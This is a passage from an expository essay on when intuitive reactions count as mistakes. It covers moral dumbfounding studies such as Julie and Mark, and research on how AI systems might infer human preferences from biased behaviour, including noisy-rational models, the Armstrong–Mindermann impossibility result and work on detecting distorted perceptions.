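A reaction to one of these problems is a mistake only if the person accepts the assumption behind the problem. Someone who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 does not agree that the two descriptions of the disease problem are equivalent. Someone who gives to charity for the sake of giving may not agree that the number of birds matters. An observer who wrongly assumes that either person agrees will record a mistake that the person did not make.

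To show that an irrelevant factor swayed a judgment, an observer has to know that nothing relevant changed at the same time. A surprise football result comes close to guaranteeing this, because it cannot affect which cases are in court. The argument about the parole judges has lasted so long because a prisoner's place in the queue may be related to the strength of the case.

A reaction can have either mark and still be useful, just as a doctor's estimates can be useful even if they are all ten points too high. After a surprise loss, the Louisiana judges presumably still gave longer sentences for burglary than for disturbing the peace.

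## Are moral gut reactions evidence about what is right?

Moral gut reactions are harder to call mistaken than other gut reactions, because people often disagree about what matters in ethics. One person may think that an act can't be wrong if it harms nobody, while another thinks that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. We have no test that shows which of them is right. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether a moral gut reaction is evidence of anything, and much of their argument concerns one short story.

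### Julie and Mark

In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues gave 31 students at the University of Virginia a story about a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who are travelling in France during a college vacation. One night they decide to have sex. Julie is already taking birth control pills, and Mark uses a condom as well. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. The researchers asked the students whether what the siblings did was OK.

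At first, only 20% of the students accepted what the siblings had done. An interviewer then challenged the others' reasons. The interviewer usually answered worries about inbreeding by saying that the siblings had used two kinds of contraception, and worries about emotional damage by saying that there had been none. By the end, 32% accepted what the siblings had done, according to *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015). The rest did not, and many people said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, which they defined as stubbornly keeping a moral judgement, while puzzled, without supporting reasons.

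Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that moral reasoning usually comes after the judgement it is supposed to support. On this view, people who hear the story feel a flash of revulsion, judge at once that the act is wrong, and only then look for arguments. This theory is about what causes moral judgements and leaves open whether they are right. Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions about that.

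### What the revulsion might be worth

Philosophers commonly reject a moral theory if it conflicts with people's intuitions. Singer (2005) questioned this practice in *Ethics and Intuitions*, arguing that if the intuitions are left over from our evolutionary history, it is not clear why they should have any authority over a theory.

Joshua Greene uses an example of incest to question whether a gut reaction justifies moral condemnation. In the example, which Lott (2016) discusses in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, Joe and Jane are siblings who grew up apart, fell in love as adults and take precautions against having children with genetic diseases. Suppose people condemn them because of an emotion that evolved to prevent birth defects, which are not a special concern here. Greene concludes that if there is no other reason to condemn the couple, people should not do so.

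Lott thinks the evolutionary story adds nothing to this argument. Wherever their revulsion came from, people can condemn incest if it has some feature that makes it wrong, and should probably stop condemning it if nobody can find one. That seems correct for someone who gives the feeling no weight of its own. But if the feeling counts as evidence, its origin matters, just as it matters whether a witness had a clear view. Revulsion that responds only to the danger of birth defects is no evidence that incest is wrong for a couple who cannot have children.

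In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an essay against human cloning, the bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) argued that widespread repugnance is initial evidence that something is wrong, and that anyone who dismisses it as timidity or superstition bears the burden of proof. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. In crucial cases, however, he called repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples include father-daughter incest, sex with animals, cannibalism, rape and murder. He thought that people's horror at these acts does not become suspect just because they cannot fully justify it.

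Revulsion at rape and murder is a poor example of wisdom that people can't put into words, because almost anyone can say what is wrong with either. Kass also gave reasons against cloning, but repugnance alone doesn't show whether a case is crucial or one that people will calmly accept in 30 years. Haidt and Hersh (2001) found that conservatives were more likely than liberals to become dumbfounded when explaining their views on sexual morality. The two groups differed most on homosexuality and much less on consensual incest. A conservative who felt homosexuality was wrong but couldn't say why might have called that feeling wisdom, while a liberal would have called it prejudice.

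Peter Railton suggested a reason to trust some of these feelings. *The affective dog and its rational tale* (Railton, 2014) draws on neuroscience to argue that the emotional system learns flexibly and does not just produce fixed responses to situations. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, reports how Railton applied this to Julie and Mark, who in his view were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. With one bullet in six chambers, five games in six end well, but one good outcome does not show that it was safe to play. Likewise, Julie and Mark may have taken a serious risk even if they escaped harm, and people who condemn them may be responding to that risk.

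### Did people believe that nobody was harmed?

Royzman and colleagues tested whether people accept the story's happy ending by asking 24 students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100 (completely believable). The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, 37 for the claim that they would never do it again, 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

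Haidt's interviewer had tried to talk people out of such doubts, so Royzman and colleagues did the same with another 28 students. Twenty-one of them disapproved of what the siblings did. To explain why, they could choose from five listed reasons about harm and add their own. The interviewer then went through the siblings' precautions and concluded that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 students who heard this changed their verdict. But the average number of listed reasons students gave fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Either before or after the challenge, 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria, these students looked dumbfounded.

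The researchers then asked the students whether they could believe what the interviewer had told them. None of the 21 could believe there would be no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe the relationship would be unaffected. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to the 17 who had dropped their reasons or said they had none. All 17 agreed they should not have given up their reasons. Six could not explain why they had, but most said they had felt pressured to or thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible.

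Many students had also dropped reasons that the interviewer's assurance did not address. Twelve had said at first that the act *could* have harmed the siblings emotionally. That can be true even if no harm occurred, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still put people in danger.

Doubts about harm don't explain every verdict, however. Five of the seven students who approved of the act also doubted that it would have no bad consequences. The two groups differed more clearly on whether the relationship would suffer, which only one of those seven expected. The students may also have expected harm because they already disapproved. Royzman and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly infer a harm when they see a wrong, and accept that this may have happened in their interviews. They reply that a student who sincerely expects harm still has a reason to disapprove, whatever led to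 that expectation.

In their last experiment, they spread the questions over several weeks so that students would be less likely to adjust one answer to fit another. Of 53 students, 36 disapproved of what Julie and Mark did. Four weeks later, the students said whether they believed the act was harmless and whether they thought breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone. Only 14 students believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless violations are acceptable. By their own standards, these 14 had no reason to disapprove, yet four of them had done so.

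Royzman and colleagues interviewed those four. One woman withdrew her judgement of the siblings, and another gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable. One man explained that he had only meant that society disapproves. The other man admitted that his answers were inconsistent but could not or would not change any of them. Royzman and colleagues count him as the only case of true dumbfounding among the 53 (about 2%).

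That figure may understate how common dumbfounding is. Thirty-nine of the 53 could not have counted as dumbfounded, because they doubted the happy ending or thought that harmless acts can be wrong. Only people who have run out of reasons can show whether people drop a judgement when that happens. In this experiment, three such people sincerely disapproved and one of them kept the judgement, but three people are far too few to estimate a rate.

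The two interpretations differ on what would change someone's mind. If Haidt is right, correcting a person's beliefs about harm should make little difference, because the revulsion remains and the person will look for another argument. If Royzman and colleagues are right, most people who disapprove are relying on a belief about what incest does to families, or on a principle that doesn't mention harm. They stop defending these in the interview but still hold them. Evidence that a particular couple ran no risk should then persuade at least some of them. The experiments favour the second interpretation for most of the students. They also show that someone who says "I just know it's wrong" can have reasons that a different question would bring out, like the card game players who could justify their choices when researchers asked about each deck.

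Some of the disapproval may concern the people in a story more than what they did. Uhlmann and Zhu found that participants were less likely to be dumbfounded when justifying a judgement of someone's character than when justifying a judgement of a harmless but offensive act. If a man laughs loudly at a stranger's funeral and no mourner hears him, he may not hurt anybody, but a friend who hears him learns something about his character.

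### Does unrelated disgust make people harsher?

If disgust drives moral condemnation, disgust from an unrelated source, such as a foul smell in the room, might make people condemn others more severely. Several well-known experiments seemed to find this effect. Landy and Goodwin (2015) conducted a meta-analysis of 50 studies, *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, and found that disgusted people were on average 0.11 standard deviations harsher. With an effect that small, someone guessing from a single verdict whether the person who gave it had smelled something foul would be right about 52% of the time. The studies showed signs of publication bias, and when they corrected for it, the effect disappeared (−0.01).

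This counts against the idea that any passing disgust can turn into moral disapproval, but it slightly supports treating moral gut reactions as evidence, because a reaction that changed with every smell would contain a lot of noise. Disgust at the act itself could still matter, since these experiments only manipulated disgust at something else.

Royzman and colleagues did ask about disgust at the story itself, and students who felt more of it were more likely to disapprove of Julie and Mark. Disgust no longer made a statistically significant difference once the researchers took into account whether students thought the relationship would suffer. But the students reported their disgust six weeks after they had judged the siblings, and there were only 53 of them, so the study could easily have missed a real influence.

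### Old feelings and new problems

Greene bases his general argument against relying on moral intuitions on what he calls the "no cognitive miracles" principle, that people should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning when they face unfamiliar moral problems. An automatic response works well only if trial and error has shaped it. In a passage that Dale (2020) quotes in *Neurons and normativity*, Greene writes that its lessons can reach us only through genes, culture or personal experience.

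If a problem is too new for any of these to have prepared us, our instincts about it are extremely unlikely to be reliable. Greene suspects that global poverty, climate change and many questions in bioethics are like this. He suggests that a problem is probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do even though they seem to agree on the non-moral facts.

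Dale objects that nobody can say how much experience makes a problem familiar. Greene treats driving a car as unfamiliar to a learner but the fear of guns as something we have learned from our culture. Yet cars, like guns, are a fairly recent invention, and most learners have spent their childhood riding in them. Almost every decision combines old elements with new ones. A doctor may know a disease well but never have treated it in this patient, with this history and these debts.

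Greene (2017) avoids some of this difficulty by asking how a feeling was learned. He describes an experiment in which a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. Researchers then let it eat its fill and put it back by the lever. Under some conditions it keeps pressing, even though it no longer wants the food. Through what computer scientists call model-free learning, the rat has attached a good feeling to the act of pressing, regardless of what it expects to get. A rat that used model-based learning would connect the lever with food and the food with its own hunger, so it would stop. Model-based learning is more flexible, but it takes more computation and leaves more room for mistakes.

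Greene thinks many moral feelings resemble the rat's. In a well-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people say pushing him is wrong, though most would pull a switch to divert the trolley from five people to one. In real life, pushing people off bridges almost always does terrible harm and saves nobody, so a feeling against it is useful. In the dilemma, pushing the man would save more lives than it takes, but people still have the same feeling against it.

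On this account, an observer need only ask whether the act still has the consequences from which people learned the feeling, not whether the whole problem is familiar. For Julie and Mark, the answer depends on the consequence. Contraception has removed most of the danger of birth defects, so revulsion that depends on this danger is out of date. If sex between siblings tends to damage families, contraception does not change that, and Greene agrees with Railton that this part of the reaction may have a good basis in experience.

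Greene also concludes that difficult moral problems favour consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. This conclusion is more doubtful, partly because many cognitive scientists reject his theory that emotion and reasoning produce different kinds of moral judgement, as Dale and Gawronski note in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*. Also, someone on a real footbridge could not know that the man's body would stop the trolley. People who have calculated that they must kill one person to save five should doubt the calculation as well as their feeling against it.

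### Huckleberry Finn and the juror

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a feeling seems wiser than a principle. Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets off in a canoe to report him. As he leaves, Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had. Two armed men hunting for runaways then ask Huck whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but cannot, and says that Jim is white. Afterwards he is sure he has done wrong.

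The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed this scene in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck has no argument against slavery, so he can only see his sympathy as weakness. Bennett thought people should sometimes revise their principles in light of their sympathies, but he didn't think sympathy should always win. A mother may have to hand her screaming child to a doctor, even if she feels a strong urge to hold on.

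Nomy Arpaly gave Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). While living with Jim on the raft, Huck has seen that Jim hopes, worries and cares about people much as Huck does. Arpaly reads Huck's reluctance to turn Jim in as a response to Jim's humanity. In her view, Huck does the right thing for the right reason, even though he would not recognise it as a reason.

A juror can be in the opposite position, with a correct principle and a mistaken feeling. Greene imagines a prosecutor who quietly stirs up a jury's racial fears and obscures the evidence just enough to let those fears decide the case, and an innocent man goes to prison. A juror may sincerely believe that race has nothing to do with guilt and still feel that the man looks guilty.

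Huck and the juror might both say that they cannot explain what they feel, but their feelings respond to different things. We can try to identify these by imagining each case with one feature changed. Huck would presumably still not want to betray Jim if Jim were white, whereas the juror's suspicion would fade if the defendant were white. This test shows which feature affects the feeling, but someone still has to decide whether it should. Huck's neighbours would have said that Jim's race and legal status mattered a great deal, and that his friendship with a boy did not.

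### Could anyone become an expert in right and wrong?

Huck's guilt is also a gut reaction, learned from neighbours who condemned anyone who helped a slave escape. He learned his sympathy from Jim. In Greene's terms, a good intuition needs good data (a representative range of cases) and a good trainer (feedback that matches what we really value). Huck's neighbours were bad trainers, even if their feedback was consistent.

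Everyday social life partly meets these requirements, which are close to the conditions Kahneman and Klein set for professional hunches. Children who break promises soon find that their friends stop trusting them. Adults see again and again which remarks hurt people and which favours cause resentment. A person with years of such experience could well sense that a plan will humiliate someone before being able to say how, and later events can show whether the feeling was right. Greene therefore thinks that moral intuitions work fairly well for cooperation within a group.

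He trusts them much less when groups disagree, because each group rewards its own members for agreeing with it. On climate change, for example, he says people may learn which view their friends welcome rather than which one is true. Someone who learns from approval can become very good at predicting what the group will condemn. If a researcher treated the group's verdict as the correct answer, this person's gut reactions would look highly accurate, and Huck's guilt would have scored better than his sympathy.

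Greene adds that when moral intuitions conflict, at least half of them must be wrong. If the question has a single right answer, this is true of any two people who contradict each other, but not of everyone's intuitions taken together. If 80% of people feel that an act is wrong and 20% feel that it is permissible, perhaps only the 20% are mistaken, though the size of the majority doesn't show which side is right.

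Sophisticated learning does not solve this problem. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton and others, argues that philosophers who appeal to their moral intuitions still need to give some reason to trust them. A record of past diagnoses can supply that reason for a doctor's hunches, but there is no similar record of past moral judgements that all sides would accept.

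Moral feelings sometimes change when people get better data. Many Americans came to accept same-sex marriage within a few years, and Railton suggests that this happened largely through empathy, as relatives, friends and colleagues came out. Greene suspects that attitudes to race have changed more slowly because families hostile to gay people can have gay children, but a racially prejudiced white couple will not unexpectedly have a black child. Knowing gay people could correct false expectations about how they live. But someone who thought gay relationships were wrong, however happy and loving, had made no prediction that this experience could refute.

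The same is true of Julie and Mark. Suppose researchers followed hundreds of couples like them and found that their families suffered no more than others. Someone who had condemned the siblings because of the risk would have a good reason to reconsider, but no data about the couples could refute someone who thinks that incest is wrong even when it is harmless.

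## Can an AI separate preference from bias by watching what people do?

An AI that learns what people want from their choices needs a rule for inferring preferences from behaviour. The simplest rule is that people choose what they prefer, but everyone sometimes clicks on the wrong thing or forgets what they came for. Most researchers therefore use a rationality model, an assumption about how a person's preferences and beliefs produce behaviour, including mistakes, which the usual model treats as noise.

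### The noisy-rational model

Suppose that r(A) and r(B) are the values a person places on two options. In the noisy-rational model, the person chooses A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, the choice is a coin toss. If β is very large, the person almost never picks the worse option.

Suppose a woman eats lunch at either a vegetarian café, which she values at 2, or a doughnut shop, which she values at 1. If β, which measures how consistently she chooses what she values more, is 1, she goes to the café 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 73% of the time. If β is 3, she goes there 95% of the time. An observer who sees only her choices cannot separate β from the strength of her preference, because a β of 3 and a difference in value of ⅓ would also give 73%. This matters little here because she prefers the café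 either way.

A systematic bias does more harm. Suppose that the smell of fresh doughnuts adds 2 to their pull whenever she walks past the shop, and that she always regrets giving in. Their pull is then 3 against the café's 2, so she goes to the café only 27% of the time. No value of β can fit this if she prefers the café, because the model always gives the preferred option at least a 50% chance. An observer using the model will conclude that she prefers doughnuts, and seeing more lunches will only make the observer more confident. If she passes the shop on half of all days, she chooses the café half the time overall, and an observer who doesn't record her route will conclude that she has no preference or chooses at random.

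An observer who records her route can fit separate values to each route and predict her lunches as well as anyone could. But the predictions would be the same whether the smell tempts her away from what she wants or gives her a craving she is happy to satisfy.

### Three explanations for a cup of tea

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed how general this problem is. They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

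Take a man who always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | How he chooses | Value of tea | Value of coffee | What to serve him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks what he values most | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational | Picks what he values least | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| No preferences | Picks tea whatever he values | 0 | 0 | Either |

Watching him for longer does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the three explanations still fit. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. They also cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an AI does for the person, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

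Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The paper's main result is that simplicity doesn't identify the right explanation here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour, so a program that describes both also describes the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The three explanations in the table add only a line or two to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

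A sensible explanation probably needs more detail, because it has to specify how much of each choice comes from bias. A judge's sentences might be 32 days longer after a surprise football loss because the judge wants the same sentences every week and disappointment adds the 32 days. Or the judge might want offenders to serve 32 days more after a loss, and carry out this wish perfectly. Both explanations contain the same number, in different places. Hardly anyone would believe the second one, because of what we think judges care about, but the sentences alone give no reason to reject it.

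The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier opinions, so any particular line between bias and preference contains information that the behaviour does not. But their case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any sensible explanation, another predicts the same behaviour by assuming that the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. It adds only two minus signs, so favouring short programs cannot rule it out. They argue that also penalising slow programs would not help.

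People nevertheless routinely judge each other's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not get from watching behaviour. These "normative assumptions" are premises about what counts as a mistake, such as that people mostly try to get what they want, or that a judge's football team has nothing to do with justice. Their result does not rule out that a few such assumptions, plus plenty of data, might be enough to separate preference from bias.

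Looking inside a person's head does not by itself remove the need for the assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he will. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. With a human, somebody first has to establish which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob. The sweating palms in the Iowa Gambling Task were hard to interpret for much the same reason.

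### Writing the biases down

Two years before that paper, Evans and colleagues had tried building specific biases into the model. Their simulated people could hold false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant was open, and could discount delayed rewards hyperbolically.

Such discounting could also explain why the woman with the two lunch options eats doughnuts. Suppose the doughnut shop is three minutes away and the café five, and that a reward delayed by t minutes keeps 1/(1 + t) of its value. When she sets out, the café is worth 2/6 = 0.33 and the doughnuts are worth 1/4 = 0.25, so she heads for the café. On the way, she passes the doughnut shop. At its door, the doughnuts are worth 1 and the café, two minutes further on, is worth 2/3, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call a person naive if she doesn't foresee this change of mind. A sophisticated person foresees it and takes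 a longer route that avoids the shop.

Their program uses Bayes' rule to find which of all the combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise best explain a person's movements. In one test, the data were three trips: the person ate doughnuts on two and took a detour around the doughnut shop to reach the café on the other. Under a model without temptation, these trips indicate a preference for doughnuts, and the detour counts as noise. The program instead gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café.

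Evans and colleagues had no true preference to compare this with, so they asked 50 people to judge the same trips. Slightly more than half (27) also thought the person preferred the café. In another experiment, people wrote explanations for a single trip without knowing whether the person had accurate information. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Someone who passed one doughnut shop and ate at another might not have known the first was open.

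Evans and colleagues used human judges as the standard, which in effect borrowed the judges' normative assumptions, and they named finding another standard as a priority for future work. The approach also depends on having the right list of biases. Steep discounting, for instance, can be a sensible response to the risk that a reward never arrives, and in that case a program that treats it as temptation would correct for a mistake the person hadn't made. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that even when people are known to discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to work out what would be best for them.

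### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn them from behaviour in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that accounted only for temptation might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and might then delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

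Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate whatever planner the person used. Because of the impossibility result, they had to make some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and also either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

The method was tested on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small grids, including naive, short-sighted and overconfident ones, each with and without noise. The score was the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred preferences, as a share of the maximum. Assuming perfect rationality scored 67% on average, and assuming noisy rationality scored 80%. Learning how people plan scored about 90% when the observer knew some of their preferences and 86% when it assumed their planning was near-optimal.

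The networks were imprecise, though. For a simulated person who planned optimally, an exact formula for optimal planning scored 98%, while the networks scored less than 90%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and that AI systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

They also removed the assumption of near-optimal planning. With an optimal person, the program then predicted actions in new grids correctly 72% of the time instead of 64%, but the preferences it inferred scored only 2.6% instead of 88.5%. A developer who checked only the predictions would have chosen the program that was worse at inferring preferences.

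### What hard decisions reveal

Some choices reveal more about a person's preferences than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss the doctor assigns to treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treating has the lower expected loss when q is greater than c, so the doctor should treat every patient whose risk exceeds c.

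An observer can therefore infer c from the risk at which the doctor starts to treat. A doctor who starts at a 10% risk has a c of 0.1, and so counts a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, Laidlaw and Russell's formula implies that 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But if every patient is either obviously having a heart attack or obviously not, all competent doctors make the same decisions, and an observer can't infer c from them, however many there are.

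The method also works for some systematic mistakes. If the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, an observer who knows this can recalculate the risks from those two measurements and find c as before. An observer who doesn't know which measurements the doctor ignores can sometimes work out both those and c, but needs to see many more decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell's results rest on the normative assumption that the doctor would rather be right than wrong, which excludes the anti-rational twin. They also assume that the observer sees everything the doctor sees, which fails when a hunch draws on something the observer can't see. Suppose a doctor with a treatment threshold of 10% treats a patient whose recorded risk is 4% because the patient's skin has turned an odd colour. An observer without that cue may conclude that the doctor is unusually afraid of missing a heart attack or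 is making mistakes.

### When a distortion looks like a different world

A person can also misperceive how their choices turn out. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI could detect this from the choices alone.

Imagine a student who chooses each evening between testing herself on a chapter and rereading it. Testing works 60% of the time and rereading 20%, where "works" means that she still remembers the chapter a week later. But she judges each session by how easy it felt, and in her case the easy sessions are exactly the ones that fail. Let μ be the true success rate of a method, u the chance that she perceives a success as a success, and v the chance that she perceives a failure as a success. The rate of success she perceives is

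ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

For this student, u = 0 and v = 1. Testing seems to her to work 40% of the time and rereading 80%, so she comes to prefer rereading. A second student perceives everything correctly, but for him those are the true rates. If both start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to choose testing on the first evening. What they then perceive follows the same odds, so their beliefs change in the same way and they remain equally likely to choose testing on every later evening. An AI that sees only their choices has to guess which student is which, yet it ought to encourage her to change method and leave him alone.

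Biechy and colleagues proved this for any number of options and any fixed values of u and v. They assumed that each session either succeeds or fails, and that both users update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a random guess at each option's success rate from their current beliefs and taking the option with the highest guess. They also assumed that the observer sees no outcomes. This matters because in their simulations, an observer who also saw the real outcomes could tell the two kinds of user apart. A tutor who saw both students' test results a week later could do the same.

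The ambiguity is also less serious for milder distortions. The formula is equivalent to ν = v + (u − v)μ, so the order of the options changes only if u is smaller than v. In one of their simulations, u was 0.75 and v was 0.15, which made true rates of 0.6 and 0.5 look like 0.51 and 0.45. The observer could not tell that the user was biased, but the user's favourite was still the best option.

### Testing people with failures

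Confirmation bias works differently, because the distortion depends on what the person already believes. In the version Biechy and colleagues studied, people always notice successes, but the more they expect an option to succeed, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes too. They can end up choosing a poor option forever. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices.

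An observer who can intervene may be able to detect this bias by making the person's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 failures were enough to separate the two groups almost completely when the observer also forced users to stay with the option. When users chose freely, separating them took 27 rounds. But the biased users in these simulations were extreme cases who registered fewer than one failure in a thousand. Weaker biases were harder to detect, and some could not be detected within 600 rounds.

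The same test can fail when the distortion is fixed. Consider a pessimist who overlooks half of all successes (u = 0.5) but recognises every failure (v = 0). True success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 look like 0.4 and 0.2. A forced failure cannot distinguish the pessimist from an undistorted person facing true rates of 0.4 and 0.2, because both see it as a failure. The student who prefers rereading is easier to identify, because she would see every forced failure as a success and the other student would not. Biechy and colleagues show that forced failures can distinguish such cases whenever v is above 0, but not how many failures are needed.

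They also leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching what people do. Their proof that watching is useless covers only fixed distortions, and a bias that changes with a person's beliefs might show in the order of that person's choices.

None of this has been tried on people, whose choices also depend on habits, moods and changing goals. Biechy and colleagues think that 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive in real use, and that AI systems should never fabricate outcomes. They suggest instead showing people true evidence against their beliefs, with their consent and when little is at stake. Even then, someone who persists after seeing such evidence may have good reason to. A nurse who stays worried after three normal readings could have confirmation bias or be right about the patient.

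### People who are still finding out what they like

Some mistakes go away as a person learns. For example, someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer about someone's preferences while that person is still learning.

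The first case is a learner whose average loss from wrong choices shrinks towards zero. An observer can easily find this person's favourite by assuming at each step that it is whatever they chose last. But the observer isn't guaranteed to learn anything more. Someone who watches only thrillers might hate everything else or might like every genre equally, so an AI wouldn't know what to recommend when the thrillers ran out.

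The observer can learn much more from a person whose choices stay noisy as their estimates of the options' values approach the truth. Suppose such a viewer ends up choosing thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. If β is 1, thrillers are worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than documentaries. Because the viewer sometimes picks a less valued genre, the observer can infer how the other options compare, much as the doctor's borderline cases show how the doctor weighs two kinds of error.

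Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's average error shrinks as choices accumulate, provided that the observer knows β and the viewer's estimates approach the truth. The student who prefers rereading doesn't meet the second condition, because she learns the wrong thing from every session and becomes surer of it with practice.

### Three ways to read a reaction

Suppose a buyer dislikes a house as soon as she reaches the doorstep and turns it down without giving a reason. An AI helping her find a home could explain her refusal in at least three ways.

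| Explanation | What she might be reacting to | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden knowledge | A faint smell of damp | Having a surveyor check for damp |
| Unusual preference | The way footsteps echo in the hall | Looking for houses with quieter halls |
| Bias | An argument in the car on the way | Visiting again on another day |

All three explanations predict the refusal equally well, but they call for different kinds of help. In the noisy-rational model, a fourth explanation is that she made a random slip, which would be a reason to do nothing.

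The AI can narrow the possibilities by collecting other evidence. A survey can show whether the house is damp, and if her dislike predicts damp in house after house, she is probably noticing something. A second visit can show whether her reaction depends on her mood. If she comes back on a better day and loves the place, the argument may have misled her the first time, or her bad mood may have made her properly critical and her good mood may have misled her the second time. Both explanations fit the two visits equally well. To choose between them, the AI has to assume which mood shows what she really wants. It could take that assumption from its designers, or it could describe both visits to her and ask.

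## Does asking people to think again settle which reactions to trust?

If an AI cannot tell which of a house buyer's two moods to trust, it could ask her. On one common view, her answer settles the matter, because a reaction is sound if the person would keep it after receiving the relevant information and thinking it over, and mistaken otherwise. Philosophers call this kind of approval reflective endorsement. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) apply the idea to investments, treating people's first choices as "untutored" and letting them reconsider the ones that conflict.

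The proposal is attractive because the normative assumption comes from the person rather than an observer. A Louisiana judge who learned that a football result had added 32 days to a sentence would probably want to remove those days. But the proposal works only if second thoughts are better than first ones, and the experimental evidence on that is mixed.

### Savage corrects himself

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave the American statistician Leonard Savage a pair of choices like the ones below. The prize depends on which of 100 lottery tickets comes up.

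| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

People choose between A and B, then between C and D. Many choose A and D, as Savage did, although this broke a principle of his own theory. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they should not affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

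Savage reconsidered, changed his second choice and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais did not think the original choices were a mistake. Giving up A means giving up a guaranteed million, whereas C offers only an 11% chance of a million.

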